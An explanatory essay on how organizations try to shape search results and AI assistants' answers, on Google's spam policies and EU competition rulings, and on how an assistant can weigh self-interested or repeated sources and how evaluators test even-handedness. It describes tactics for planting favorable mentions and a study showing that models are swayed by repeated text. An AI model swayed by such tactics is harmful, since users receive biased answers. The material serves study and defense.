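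Whether a link counts as *link spam* depends on its purpose, and labeling a paid link can make it acceptable. Google treats a link as one site's recommendation of another, so it forbids buying links to gain rank, including by sending a blogger a free boiler in exchange for a review with a link. But Pellworth may pay for a link as advertising if the host site marks it "sponsored" or "nofollow" in the page's code, so that Google doesn't count it as a recommendation. This solution works for links but doesn't carry over well to AI answers, because a paid sentence praising Pellworth can influence an assistant without containing a link to label.

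Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a rule against mass-produced pages, or *scaled content abuse*. A site breaks the rule if it generates many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether a person or a model wrote them. Pellworth could publish a separate page for each of its 40 boilers, with the right manual and spare parts, but publishing 5,000 nearly identical pages, each on "the best boiler in" a different town, would break the rule.

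The *site reputation policy*, announced at the same time, covers outside material that a site publishes mainly because the site already ranks well. A typical case is a medical website that hosts someone else's page about casinos. Google can't observe a publisher's motives, so its reviewers look for signs of them, none decisive on its own, such as whether the page matches the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. The policy exempts press-release services, forums, and advertising articles meant for a publication's own readers, so it leaves open several channels that organizations use to plant favorable claims.

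None of these five rules requires Google to check whether a page is true. A rival could publish one well-written, visible page falsely claiming that Pellworth's boilers leak without breaking any of them. A separate rule on fraud covers intentionally false information about a business, but Google's examples are mostly of impostors and fake customer support.

Pellworth's other option is to send Google a defamation complaint. If Google receives many valid complaints about a site, it may also demote the site's other pages. This protects people from sites that specialize in smears, but it gives organizations a reason to file as many complaints as they can against a persistent critic's website. Protecting critics therefore depends largely on how carefully Google decides which complaints are valid.

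### The May 2026 amendment

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. According to Schwartz in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the old definition covered only manipulation aimed at "ranking content highly", while the new one also covers attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google described this as a clarification, and PPC Land points out that the change added no new rules.

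The amendment still matters because it covers organizations that want to change an answer without raising the rank of any page. But the policy's definitions of link spam, cloaking and scaled content abuse still refer only to search rankings. Google's guide also treats mass-producing pages to manipulate AI responses as scaled content abuse. Google reserves the right to act against spam that its policy doesn't list, which lets it punish new tricks, but firms can't always tell in advance what it will punish.

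The uncertainty is greatest for mentions on other people's websites. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices the spam policy forbids, but the phrase comes from the guide, which says only that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Gary Illyes and a colleague at Google went further at an event in Sydney that May, warning against buying mentions and comparing them to paid links, which Google's systems detect and ignore.

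Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* objects that nobody outside Google knows where Google draws the line between earning a mention and engineering one. Pellworth might have an engineer answer questions in a home-repair forum under her own name, ask satisfied customers to post there, or offer them a $50 discount for doing so. All three would produce mentions that Pellworth wanted, and the posts might all be true. Under the comparison with paid links, the discount would count as manipulation. It is less clear how Google would treat asking customers to post without offering a discount, as many honest businesses do.

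The objection is weaker against GEO as a whole. The amendment poses little risk to firms that only do accurate work on their own pages.

### Enforcement since May

Google released four spam updates in 2026, in March, June, August and September. These updates change the automated systems that catch spam its regular ranking has missed. The interval between them had shrunk to 37 days by October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. More frequent updates suggest more effort, but not that Google is targeting manipulated AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) notes that Google hadn't said whether the August update targeted such answers.

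GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four sites that lost heavily in that update, including one that lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. All four relied on mass-produced pages, and several had text that a detection tool attributed to AI. Penalized sites can also drop out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of ChatGPT when it bases an answer on Google's results.

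Manual actions may be increasing as well. In October, the consultant Marie Haynes told Schwartz that requests for help with them had gone from almost none to several a week (*Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*, 2026). Most came from long-established, legitimate businesses, and the penalties were for thin, mass-produced or otherwise spammy content. Consultants who sell recovery services benefit from alarm about penalties, and they see only the firms that come to them.

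Lily Ray, another consultant, studied the self-written rankings that had worked so well on assistants. Across 100 searches for business software, 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a firm's own "best of" list did not recommend that firm, Rijo reports. Ray's earlier research, *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, put the figure at 69%. Google may have learned to discount such lists, but Ray also found that the recommendations went to established market leaders, which might have won them anyway. Comparing the firms that published lists with similar firms that didn't would help separate the two explanations.

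The clearest evidence of enforcement concerns mass-produced pages, which Google already prohibited before May. None of these reports identifies a site that Google punished specifically for manipulating an AI answer. If Google treats bought mentions as it says it treats bought links, it may ignore them, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from a campaign that failed on its own.

### A spam rule that is also a competition rule

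Google's ranking rules also affect who earns money from search, as a dispute over its site reputation policy shows. A regional newspaper might carry a "best boilers" section written by a comparison company, which shares its sales commissions with the paper. If Google decides the section exists mainly to exploit the newspaper's rank, it can push the section far down the results. That may protect people from a poor guide, but it also costs the newspaper income, and Google itself sells ads shown to people searching for boilers.

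The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* describes publishers' complaints that the penalties were affecting ordinary commercial partnerships. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat the businesses that depend on them.

Google partly gave way. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), a manual action for this offense has affected only searchers outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since August 30, 2026. Inside the area, Google may instead treat the disputed section as separate from its host and let it rank independently over time, so the same page can rank differently in Britain and France. Owners who disagree can ask for reconsideration, and some can then go to mediation.

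Google and the Commission describe the change differently. Google calls it an adjustment to enforcement and warns that applying the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. A Commission spokesman quoted in Citizen Digital's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) takes Google's side and counts the change as a cost of the law.

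The European arrangement seems like the better rule in principle. The complaint against the boiler guide is that it benefits from a reputation it didn't earn, and ranking it separately removes that advantage without adding a punishment. It may not work as well in practice, since Google says the separation isn't automatic and that a section keeps some of its host's ranking signals at first. Comparing search results in Britain and France could show whether people in France actually see more spam.

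### Should a search engine be neutral?

Some critics argued for *search neutrality*, a duty to treat all websites equally, which went much further than limits on penalties. The best-known advocates were Adam and Shivaun Raff, who started the price-comparison site Foundem in 2005. According to *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), Google changed its algorithm on June 26, 2006, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. It kept a top place on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines.

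*Search Engine Neutrality?* (Lewis, 2009) quotes a New York Times article in which Adam Raff proposed that results should be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance". Foundem offered a service similar to one of Google's own, so Google had a possible motive to demote it. The other engines' rankings are some evidence that Foundem hadn't suddenly become worse, but they aren't conclusive, because Google might have decided sooner than its competitors that people searching for a product would rather see shops than another comparison site.

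A more general argument for neutrality depends on a search engine's power rather than its motives. *Principles of Search Neutrality* (2009) compares search to the physical networks that carry internet traffic and argues that a bottleneck at any layer can cause problems. A firm that disappears from the dominant search engine may lose most of its customers even if its website still works.

The law professor James Grimmelmann, in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, replied that search is "inherently subjective", because an engine has to guess what each user wants. Someone who types "Pellworth boiler" may want to buy one, repair one or read about the recall, and no order of results is correct for all three. A regulator would need an objective standard and would end up imposing one that users hadn't chosen. Grimmelmann expected neutrality rules to make results "spammier, more confusing,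 and less diverse", since people use search engines partly to avoid websites whose owners want their attention. Manne and Wright questioned whether biased results reflect a market failure or do enough harm to justify regulation at all.

Grimmelmann's reply is a convincing argument against requiring search engines to treat every site alike. Any useful ranking treats sites unequally, and Google could hardly fight spam if each demoted site could demand its old place back. Ranking requires judgment, but that doesn't excuse every judgment. A wine critic's scores are also subjective, and readers would still object if the critic owned one of the vineyards being scored.

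### Google Shopping and favoring one's own service

European regulators concentrated on that narrower problem. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for putting its own price-comparison service at the top of its results while its algorithms could demote competing services. Foundem was among the complainants. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

The Commission could bring this case without knowing the correct order of price-comparison sites. It had to show that Google demoted competing services but exempted its own, and that this harmed competition. This avoids much of Grimmelmann's objection, because comparing how Google treats two similar services doesn't require an objective measure of relevance. Google's current spam policy does apply to pages on its own sites, although a company can also favor itself through page layout.

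The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has since made the prohibition explicit for the largest platforms. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favoring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million was for restrictions in its app store. The Commission objected to Google giving its own services higher positions and extra pictures and filters that similar services didn't get.

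Google has changed its European results in response, but claims that their quality has fallen sharply, according to Ars Technica's *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches* (2026). This could be true, since a built-in hotel comparison may save people time and equal treatment can make results worse for users. But Google has an interest in emphasizing the decline, so independent measurements would be more persuasive.

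The Commission and Google are still discussing how the decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The SEO firm SE Ranking found that up to about a fifth of AI Mode's citations went to Google's own properties, according to Search Engine Journal. That share doesn't prove favoritism, since Google owns YouTube, where many people post useful reviews. A fairer test would compare how often AI Mode cites a YouTube review and an equally informative review on another site.

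### When ten links become one paragraph

Schwartz (2026) reports in *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that AI Overviews now appear on 80% of Google searches. In *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) reproduces Google's account of how it produces them. Google says it gives the model snippets from the ordinary search results, and the model links to pages that support its response.

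This makes small differences in rank more important. If a consumer magazine's critical test of Pellworth's boiler slips from fourth to sixth in the results, a careful buyer can still find it on a page of ten links. But if the model receives snippets from only the top five pages, the test plays no part in the answer unless one of the model's own related queries retrieves it.

Users also lose a way to notice disagreement between sources. On a traditional results page, the headline "Pellworth named boiler of the year" might appear just above "Pellworth recalls 9,000 boilers", so the user can see that the two need comparing. An AI answer may reconcile them or leave one out before the user sees either. The links beside the answer don't fully solve this, because Google chooses them to support the response. Google does aim for a diverse set of sources, but a page that contradicts the answer is less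 likely to appear.

Grimmelmann's objection to neutrality applies even more strongly to assistants, since writing an answer takes more judgment than ordering a list. Grimmelmann later argued in *Speech Engines* that search engines are best understood as advisors to their users, rather than as neutral conduits or editors with opinions of their own. That description fits an assistant better than a list of links. People expect an advisor to leave things out, but they trust it to have no private reason for doing so.

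Organizations and critics left out of an answer have less protection than those Google penalizes. A site under a manual action receives a notice and can appeal, but a site left out of an answer has no notice to receive or decision to appeal, because Google hasn't accused it of anything. Google offers site owners a report on how their pages perform in its AI features, so the magazine might see its appearances fall. It would still have to work out whether Google had judged its boiler test less relevant or less trustworthy, or already had enough sources.

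## How an assistant should weigh the evidence and write the answer

An assistant that answers a question about Pellworth does some of the work of an encyclopedia, a newsroom and a search engine. The rules for these three differ most on what counts as evidence.

| | Encyclopedia (Wikipedia) | Newsroom | Search engine (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may speak | Anyone may edit, but people with a stake should propose changes on the talk page | Reporters write, and the subject gets a chance to reply | Anyone may publish a page, and Google decides where it ranks |
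| What counts as evidence | Reliable published sources, with the subject's own pages only for plain facts about itself | Documents, records and interviews that a reporter has checked | Relevance and reputation, with little checking of whether a page is true |
| How people disclose conflicts | Paid editors name their employer and client | Labels on advertising, and separate staff for sales and news | Labels on ads, and tags on paid links |
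| How errors get fixed | Any editor can fix them, in a public history | The newsroom publishes a correction | The page's owner fixes the page, and can appeal if Google penalizes the site |

An assistant should follow the evidence standards of Wikipedia and newsrooms because it uses its own voice to repeat what it finds. Google's looser standard suits a list of other people's pages.

### What OpenAI's objectivity rules leave open

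OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the company's models to pursue their own agenda by steering users. Steering includes hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. By default, the models should also take an objective point of view. On factual questions, they should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Where people disagree, the models should give the strongest argument for each significant view, with more attention to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. When there is no reasonable opposing view, they should answer plainly, without false neutrality.

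Objectivity remains a strong default in the October 2026 edition. Newsroom America reports that users and operators can still get a particular slant, but only if they ask for it explicitly, and that the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. So a user who mentions working at Pellworth and asks whether its boilers are any good should get the same facts as everyone else.

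These rules leave much undecided about named organizations. The ban on agendas covers only the model's own, so an assistant can still pass on Pellworth's agenda by faithfully repeating its press release. OpenAI's worked examples of objectivity are mostly about subjects such as taxes on the wealthy and affirmative action, which are hard because people hold different values. Whether a boiler breaks down is a question of fact, but it is hard to answer because people who sell boilers wrote most of the available text. OpenAI doesn't define a reliable source in these rules, or explain what to do when the best-informed source also has a stake in the answer.

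Dividing attention among claims by how widely they are accepted, as well as by the evidence for them, creates another weakness, because a company can make its claim look widely accepted by getting enough websites to repeat it. When acceptance and evidence conflict on a factual point about an organization, an assistant should go by the evidence.

### Why self-praise proves little

A statement is good evidence if people make it much more often when it is true than when it is false. Statisticians measure this with the *likelihood ratio*:

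likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose half of all boiler makers are good and half are bad, so Pellworth starts with a 50% chance of being good. Suppose also that 98% of good firms publish a page praising their own reliability, and so do 95% of bad ones, since the page costs almost nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.95 = 1.03, so Pellworth's page raises the probability that the firm is good from 50% to 50.8%.

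If Pellworth also passes an independent test that good firms pass four times as often as bad ones, the odds become 1.03 × 4, or about 4.1 to 1, and the probability rises to about 80.5%. Without Pellworth's own page it would have been 80%, so the page adds about half a percentage point.

The percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever good and bad firms are about equally likely to say the same thing. That isn't true of everything an interested source publishes. If Pellworth admits on its website that its boiler is louder than average, an assistant can believe it, because hardly any firm would say so about a quiet boiler. A certificate number that anyone can look up is also better evidence than an adjective, because a firm without the certificate would risk getting caught. An assistant should judge how easily a bad firm could have made each statement, rather than apply one fixed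 discount to everything Pellworth says.

Counting copies as separate evidence causes a larger error. Suppose Pellworth sends out a press release about its reliability and ten trade websites reprint it. An assistant might treat each article as a modest independent endorsement, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten of these multiply to odds of about 58 to 1, so the assistant would be 98% sure that Pellworth is good. But the websites checked nothing and would have reprinted a bad firm's press release just as readily, so the ten articles together should get the same ratio as the original press release, about 1.03.

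Respectable sources can overlap in the same way. Two newspapers that rely on one regulator's report count as one source for the fault in the valve, although the second helps confirm that the first quoted the report correctly.

Language models seem prone to this mistake. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, product or organization, such as where an organization had its headquarters. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how the attribution changed the models' choices. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, which is a reasonable starting point.

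When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice under the same account name, all 13 models switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the account's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Showing a separate copy from each of two accounts produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both accounts above a single copy produced a shift of only 6. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it.

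Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79%. The experiment used older models, which had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so current assistants may do better. A developer could also remove duplicates before the model reads the search results, although Schuster and colleagues caution that this is harder with real documents than with their identical tables. For example, ten trade websites running the same story will usually change the headline and a few sentences.

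### What silence can show

The information an organization leaves out can be better evidence than the information it publishes. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why buyers can learn from a seller's silence about a fact the seller could prove.

Suppose five manufacturers make boilers with efficiency scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Each knows its own score and can publish a certified score for free. If none of them did, buyers would assume that every boiler had the average score of 70, so the makers of the two best boilers would do better by publishing. Buyers would then expect a silent manufacturer to have a score of 60, the average of the remaining three, so the maker of the 70 would publish as well. The remaining two scores average 55, so the maker of the 60 would also do better by publishing. Only the maker of the worst boiler gains nothing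 by publishing, and buyers can work out its score from its silence.

The argument holds only if the seller has the information and buyers know that it does. Publishing must cost little, and lying must be difficult or carry a penalty. Buyers must also notice when the information is missing and agree on which results are better.

It is reasonable to assume these conditions hold for a large manufacturer's efficiency rating, but they often fail elsewhere. If a certified noise test costs $20,000 and a small firm sells 50 boilers a year, the test adds $400 to the price of each boiler sold that year. If the firm publishes no noise rating, that is better evidence that it is small than that its boilers are loud. A hospital may have no right to discuss a patient's case. No certificate can prove that a senator never took a bribe, so her failure to produce one isn't evidence that she did.

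An assistant is well placed to notice when a manufacturer leaves out a figure, which few buyers do. It can read the data sheets of ten manufacturers and report that nine of them publish a noise level and Pellworth doesn't. But it must make sure that Pellworth hasn't published the figure elsewhere. The figure may be in a manual that the assistant couldn't open, or on a page that its crawler missed. If it hasn't checked Pellworth's own documents, it should only tell the user that it couldn't find the figure.

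### A procedure for the answer

An assistant can put these points into practice in seven steps:

1. Fix the question that the user needs answered.
2. Trace each important claim back to whoever made it first.
3. Look for support from someone with no stake who did their own checking.
4. Attribute any claim that still rests on an interested source's word.
5. Include criticism that could change the user's decision.
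6. State what the evidence doesn't cover.
7. Apply the same test to the organization's rivals.

Suppose a user with a small flat asks whether Pellworth is a good choice for a new boiler. The assistant's search returns fifteen pages: Pellworth's product page, ten trade articles, a consumer magazine's test of twelve boilers, a regulator's notice about a recall, a competitor's comparison page and a forum thread.

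The user wants to know about safety, reliability, noise and running costs, and probably doesn't care about Pellworth's history or awards. The assistant should stay close to the question as asked. Mowshowitz quotes the new Model Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A user who asks about Pellworth may be glad to hear that another boiler did better in the test, but didn't ask for a survey of the whole market.

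The ten trade articles all contain the same sentence about using 20% less gas, and the assistant traces it to a press release. Eleven of the fifteen pages therefore come from Pellworth, which leaves the user with five sources. Of these, the magazine and the regulator are the most likely to be independent. The assistant should still check how the magazine makes money. A magazine that buys its own boilers and accepts no commissions deserves more weight than one that earns $50 whenever a reader buys through its link.

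The magazine measured a gas saving of 5%, so the assistant should lead with that figure rather than Pellworth's 20%. The assistant can take the warranty length from Pellworth's page, because Pellworth sets the warranty.

To decide which criticism to include, the assistant can use OpenAI's definition of lying by omission, which is deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The recall would change that understanding, and so would the fact that the regulator has since closed the case, so the assistant includes both. The competitor writes on its page that "installers report" frequent failures but names no installer and gives no number, so the assistant leaves that out.

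None of the sources covers how often the boilers break down after the first few years, and an assistant may fill that gap with a guess. When Schuster and colleagues let the 13 models they tested answer that a question couldn't be settled, nine gave that answer an average probability below 13%, although the tables offered no way to tell which version was true.

Finally, the assistant looks for recalls by the other manufacturers it plans to mention. If it searched for problems only at Pellworth, it would make Pellworth look worse than a competitor with the same record. It finds that Corrick, which made the winning boiler, had a recall in 2022.

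A poor answer might read:

> Pellworth is widely regarded as one of the most reliable names in home heating. Its boilers use 20% less gas than conventional models and have won praise across the trade press. As with any brand, some customers have reported issues, but Pellworth is committed to safety and has a dedicated support team. It would be an excellent choice for a small flat.

The assistant could cite a page for nearly every part of this, and a user who opened the links would find that they matched the text. But "widely regarded" comes from counting ten copies of a press release as separate sources, and "some customers have reported issues" makes a regulator's finding sound like ordinary complaints. The commitment to safety is Pellworth's description of itself.

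A good answer is longer but still fits in one paragraph:

> Probably, yes. Pellworth came third in a consumer magazine's test of twelve boilers this year and was one of the quietest, which should suit a small flat. It used about 5% less gas than average, well short of the 20% Pellworth advertises. Pellworth recalled 9,000 boilers in 2024 because a valve could leak carbon monoxide, and the regulator closed the case in 2025. Corrick, which came first in the test, also had a recall in 2022. I couldn't find independent figures on how often either make breaks down after the first few years, so it's worth comparing the warranties before you decide.

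The second answer recommends Pellworth too, but its reasons don't depend on Pellworth's own claims. It also avoids the opposite fault of reporting that Pellworth claims one thing and critics allege another, then telling the user to do more research. OpenAI ranks confident right answers first, hedged right answers second, and no answer third. The assistant has good evidence about noise and gas use, so it should state those results without hedging and express doubt only about long-term reliability. OpenAI also prefers that models express uncertainty in ordinary language rather than percentages, so the assistant can reason with likelihood ratios but write "probably" in its answer.

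The procedure takes time and money, since tracing a claim may require several extra searches. A user who asks for Pellworth's telephone number doesn't need it. It makes sense to check more when the possible harm is greater, such as when a user asks which surgeon to trust rather than which kettle to buy.

### Hard cases

Tarn Heating, another invented firm, has been making boilers for a year and has never appeared in a newspaper or a magazine test. Hardly any small firms get independent coverage, whether they are good or bad, so the lack of it is no evidence against Tarn. If the assistant applied the procedure mechanically, it would have nothing to say about Tarn, which would add to the large advantage household names already have. It can instead describe what Tarn says it offers, attribute those claims to Tarn, and look for facts that don't depend on publicity, such as an entry in a safety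 certification register or the name of the company that insures its warranty. It might write that Tarn is certified and cheaper than its competitors but that nobody independent seems to have tested its boilers. Some users will accept that risk for a lower price, and the assistant should leave the choice to them.

A company that many people dislike can still be right about a fact. Suppose a chemical company caused a spill, and hundreds of web pages repeat that it injured 400 people. The company says the number was 40 and links to court findings that confirm it. The assistant should write that the spill injured 40 people, according to the court, rather than that the company "claims" 40 people were hurt. The company's interest affects only how far to trust its own word, and here the court's findings support the figure. The assistant should leave the rest of its description of the company's record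 unchanged.

The same applies if a user asks why the company injured 400 people. Under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, the facts in an answer already shouldn't change with the phrasing of the question, and OpenAI said in its August 2026 release notes that it had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The assistant should briefly correct the number, then explain the spill. The company can also take its evidence to the developer's correction channel, but an assistant that reads the court's findings shouldn't have to wait for that.

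Politicians pose a different problem, because independent sources may be scarce even when coverage is plentiful. Suppose nearly everything written about a state senator comes from one website that supports her and another that wants her defeated. Giving each website half of the answer would only average two campaigns. The assistant should start with records that come from neither website, such as her votes, the text of her bills and her financial disclosures. It still has to choose which votes to mention, and both websites will have picked the ones that suit them. If the user asks about housing, listing all of her votes on major housing bills is fairer than choosing three that seem revealing.

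Partisan sources are most useful when they go against their own side. If the hostile website reports that the senator returned an improper donation, or the friendly one reports that she missed a third of her votes, the assistant can give the report considerable weight. It should give little weight to the size of a website's audience. All the models that Schuster and colleagues tested leaned toward newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, but an account may have a million followers only because people enjoy reading its attacks on the senator.

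An assistant should discount planted criticism just as it discounts planted praise. Suppose a dozen forum posts say, in similar words, that Pellworth's heat exchangers crack within a year, and the earliest post links to a competitor's website. The assistant shouldn't write that "some users report" cracking, because that would repeat the rumor while sounding careful. If the user asks about the rumor directly, the assistant should say where the rumor seems to have started and that it found no recall or test to support the claim.

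The decision is harder when the accusation is about safety and the source is merely unknown. Three strangers who report carbon monoxide leaks may be inventing them, or they may be the first victims of a real fault. A model number, a date and a reference for a complaint to the regulator make the reports more believable, though a determined competitor could fake most of these. A user could die for lack of a warning, whereas an unnecessary one loses them only the price of an alarm. If the user already owns the model, the assistant could mention a few unconfirmed reports of leaks and recommend a carbon monoxide alarm and an inspection. It shouldn't tell someone choosing a boiler that Pellworth's boilers leak.

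The last case is a user who openly asks for promotional copy. A Pellworth employee has the authority to ask for an advertisement, and an advertisement doesn't have to be balanced. It may praise the quiet motor and leave out a recall that ended a year ago, but it must not say that Pellworth has never had a safety problem. OpenAI's default against misleading people covers third parties as well as users. It makes an exception for invented statistics in a satirical article because the person asking has no reasonable expectation that they are true. Readers of an advertisement do expect its figures to be true. If the employee wants to use the 20% figure, the assistant should point out that a published test found 5% and ask for evidence for the higher number.

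The form of the copy can also mislead readers. The same employee might ask for ten forum posts in the voices of satisfied customers. Even if every sentence were accurate, readers would think ten customers had recommended the boiler. The assistant should offer to write one post under Pellworth's own name instead.

### Ignore it, discount it or penalize it

People who agree on the facts about an organization's lobbying can still disagree about how an assistant should use them. The assistant could judge a claim only by its content, trust it less because of who is behind it, or hold the lobbying against the organization.

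The case for ignoring a claim's source is that the claim is true or false whoever makes it. Dismissing a correct warranty term because Pellworth published it would be a reasoning error. An assistant often can't tell who is behind a page. Small firms also have little choice but to promote themselves, and judging only the content treats a plumber the same as a multinational.

Judging a claim by its content alone works well when the assistant can check it. If the court found that 40 people were hurt, it doesn't matter that the company supplied the link to the findings. But an assistant can't inspect a boiler, and "our valves last twenty years" looks the same whether an honest or a dishonest firm wrote it. When the assistant can't check a claim, it needs to know who wrote it and what they stood to gain. Judging content alone also misses omissions, since Pellworth could publish only true facts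 and leave out the recall.

Discounting is closer to what people do. *Under the Influence*, a 2026 paper on how well models resist persuasion, reviews research on this habit, which psychologists call *epistemic vigilance*. In one example it cites, people found scientific research less credible once they learned that private money had paid for it. The likelihood ratio justifies the habit, since a source that would make the same claim whether or not it were true provides little evidence for it.

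One objection is that models may be bad at taking a speaker's motives into account. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this. According to AI Paper Notes, which summarizes research papers, the models did very well in controlled tests, with correlations above 0.9. On real sponsored YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2, and a simple prompt raised it only to 0.31. Like real advertisements, the pages an assistant reads about Pellworth contain a lot besides the motive.

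Models may also think too well of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) finds that models attribute more charitable motives to a whistleblower than humans do. It also compares the models' ratings with readings of their internal states. The low ratings for self-interest and intent to harm came from a weak internal signal, so the models weren't hiding a suspicion they had formed. Their ratings did exaggerate duty and concern for others. The study wasn't about companies, but if models are equally charitable toward a marketing department, asking them to be more candid may not make them suspicious enough.

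Another objection is that trusting interested sources less rewards firms that hide their interest over firms that disclose it. If an assistant trusts a page less because it carries Pellworth's name, Pellworth has a reason to publish the same page under someone else's.

Both objections are much weaker if the assistant asks whether anyone independent checked the claim instead of guessing the author's motives. It then trusts an anonymous blog with no sign of checking no more than Pellworth's own website, so Pellworth gains little by using one to hide its involvement. The assistant does have to recognize evidence of genuine checking, such as a description of how a magazine ran its test, and some firms will learn to fake that too. But faking a test takes more work than writing a slogan, and a real laboratory can expose the fake by repeating the measurements.

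People who favor a penalty argue that discounting doesn't deter anyone. Suppose a campaign of planted articles costs Pellworth $5,000 and the assistant detects it 80% of the time. If an undetected campaign brings in $100,000, the expected profit is $15,000, because a detected one loses only the $5,000 spent on it. If the assistant also described Pellworth less favorably whenever it detected a campaign, and Pellworth lost $20,000 in sales each time, the expected penalty would be $16,000 and the campaign would lose money on average.

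The calculation is sound as far as it goes, but the penalty also harms the user. Someone who asks for a quiet boiler and hears less about Pellworth's gets worse advice because of something Pellworth's marketing department did. Competitors can also fake a campaign, as they can fake hidden instructions. OpenAI's rules support the same conclusion, since they forbid a model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. If anyone punishes Pellworth, it should be the developer, which can compare thousands of conversations, notify the company and hear an appeal, much as Google does with its manual actions.

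Discounting is therefore the best general policy, and it still allows an assistant to report proven manipulation. Suppose a regulator fines Pellworth for writing fake customer reviews. If 5% of good firms and 20% of bad firms do this, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the 80% probability that Pellworth is a good firm falls back to about 50%. The assistant should mention the fine for the same reason it mentions the recall. The fine matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on Pellworth's ten-year warranty, but it has little bearing on how quiet the boiler is, and the magazine's noise measurements still stand.

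## How to audit even-handedness toward named organizations

An assistant could follow this procedure carefully for Pellworth and carelessly for Corrick, and a user who read only one answer could not tell. Detecting the difference requires an audit, in which someone asks the assistant many questions about several organizations and compares the answers. Most of the audits that developers have published are about politics. Their tests are a useful starting point but need large changes before they can show whether an assistant treats two boiler makers fairly.

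### How developers test for political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called *Paired Prompts*. The tester gives a model two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing sides, such as one favoring Democratic healthcare policy and one favoring Republican policy. The full set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Another model then grades the answers on three measures: whether both requests got similar depth, engagement and evidence (*even-handedness*), whether an answer acknowledges the other side (*opposing perspectives*), and whether the model declines a request (*refusals*).

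In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Developers have since replaced most of these models. The comparison was also flawed because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference.

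Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same pairs, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models were therefore more consistent than people, but both could still make the same mistakes.

Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one said only that the issue was complex and views differed, or in which one side got a much better argument. Claude failed such pairs. An auditor of organizations should fail them too, because an assistant that describes Corrick's strengths in detail and says of Pellworth only that opinions vary has treated them unequally, even if it criticizes neither.

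Newer Claude models score higher. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. But scores from different reports are hard to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older models changed too.

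The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed a 99% score for three newer models in October, but that the site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that figure. The site, which describes itself as machine-run, ran its own test with 36 pairs. Graders from other companies passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 35 or 36 of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, the margins of error range from 82% to 100%, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the 99%.

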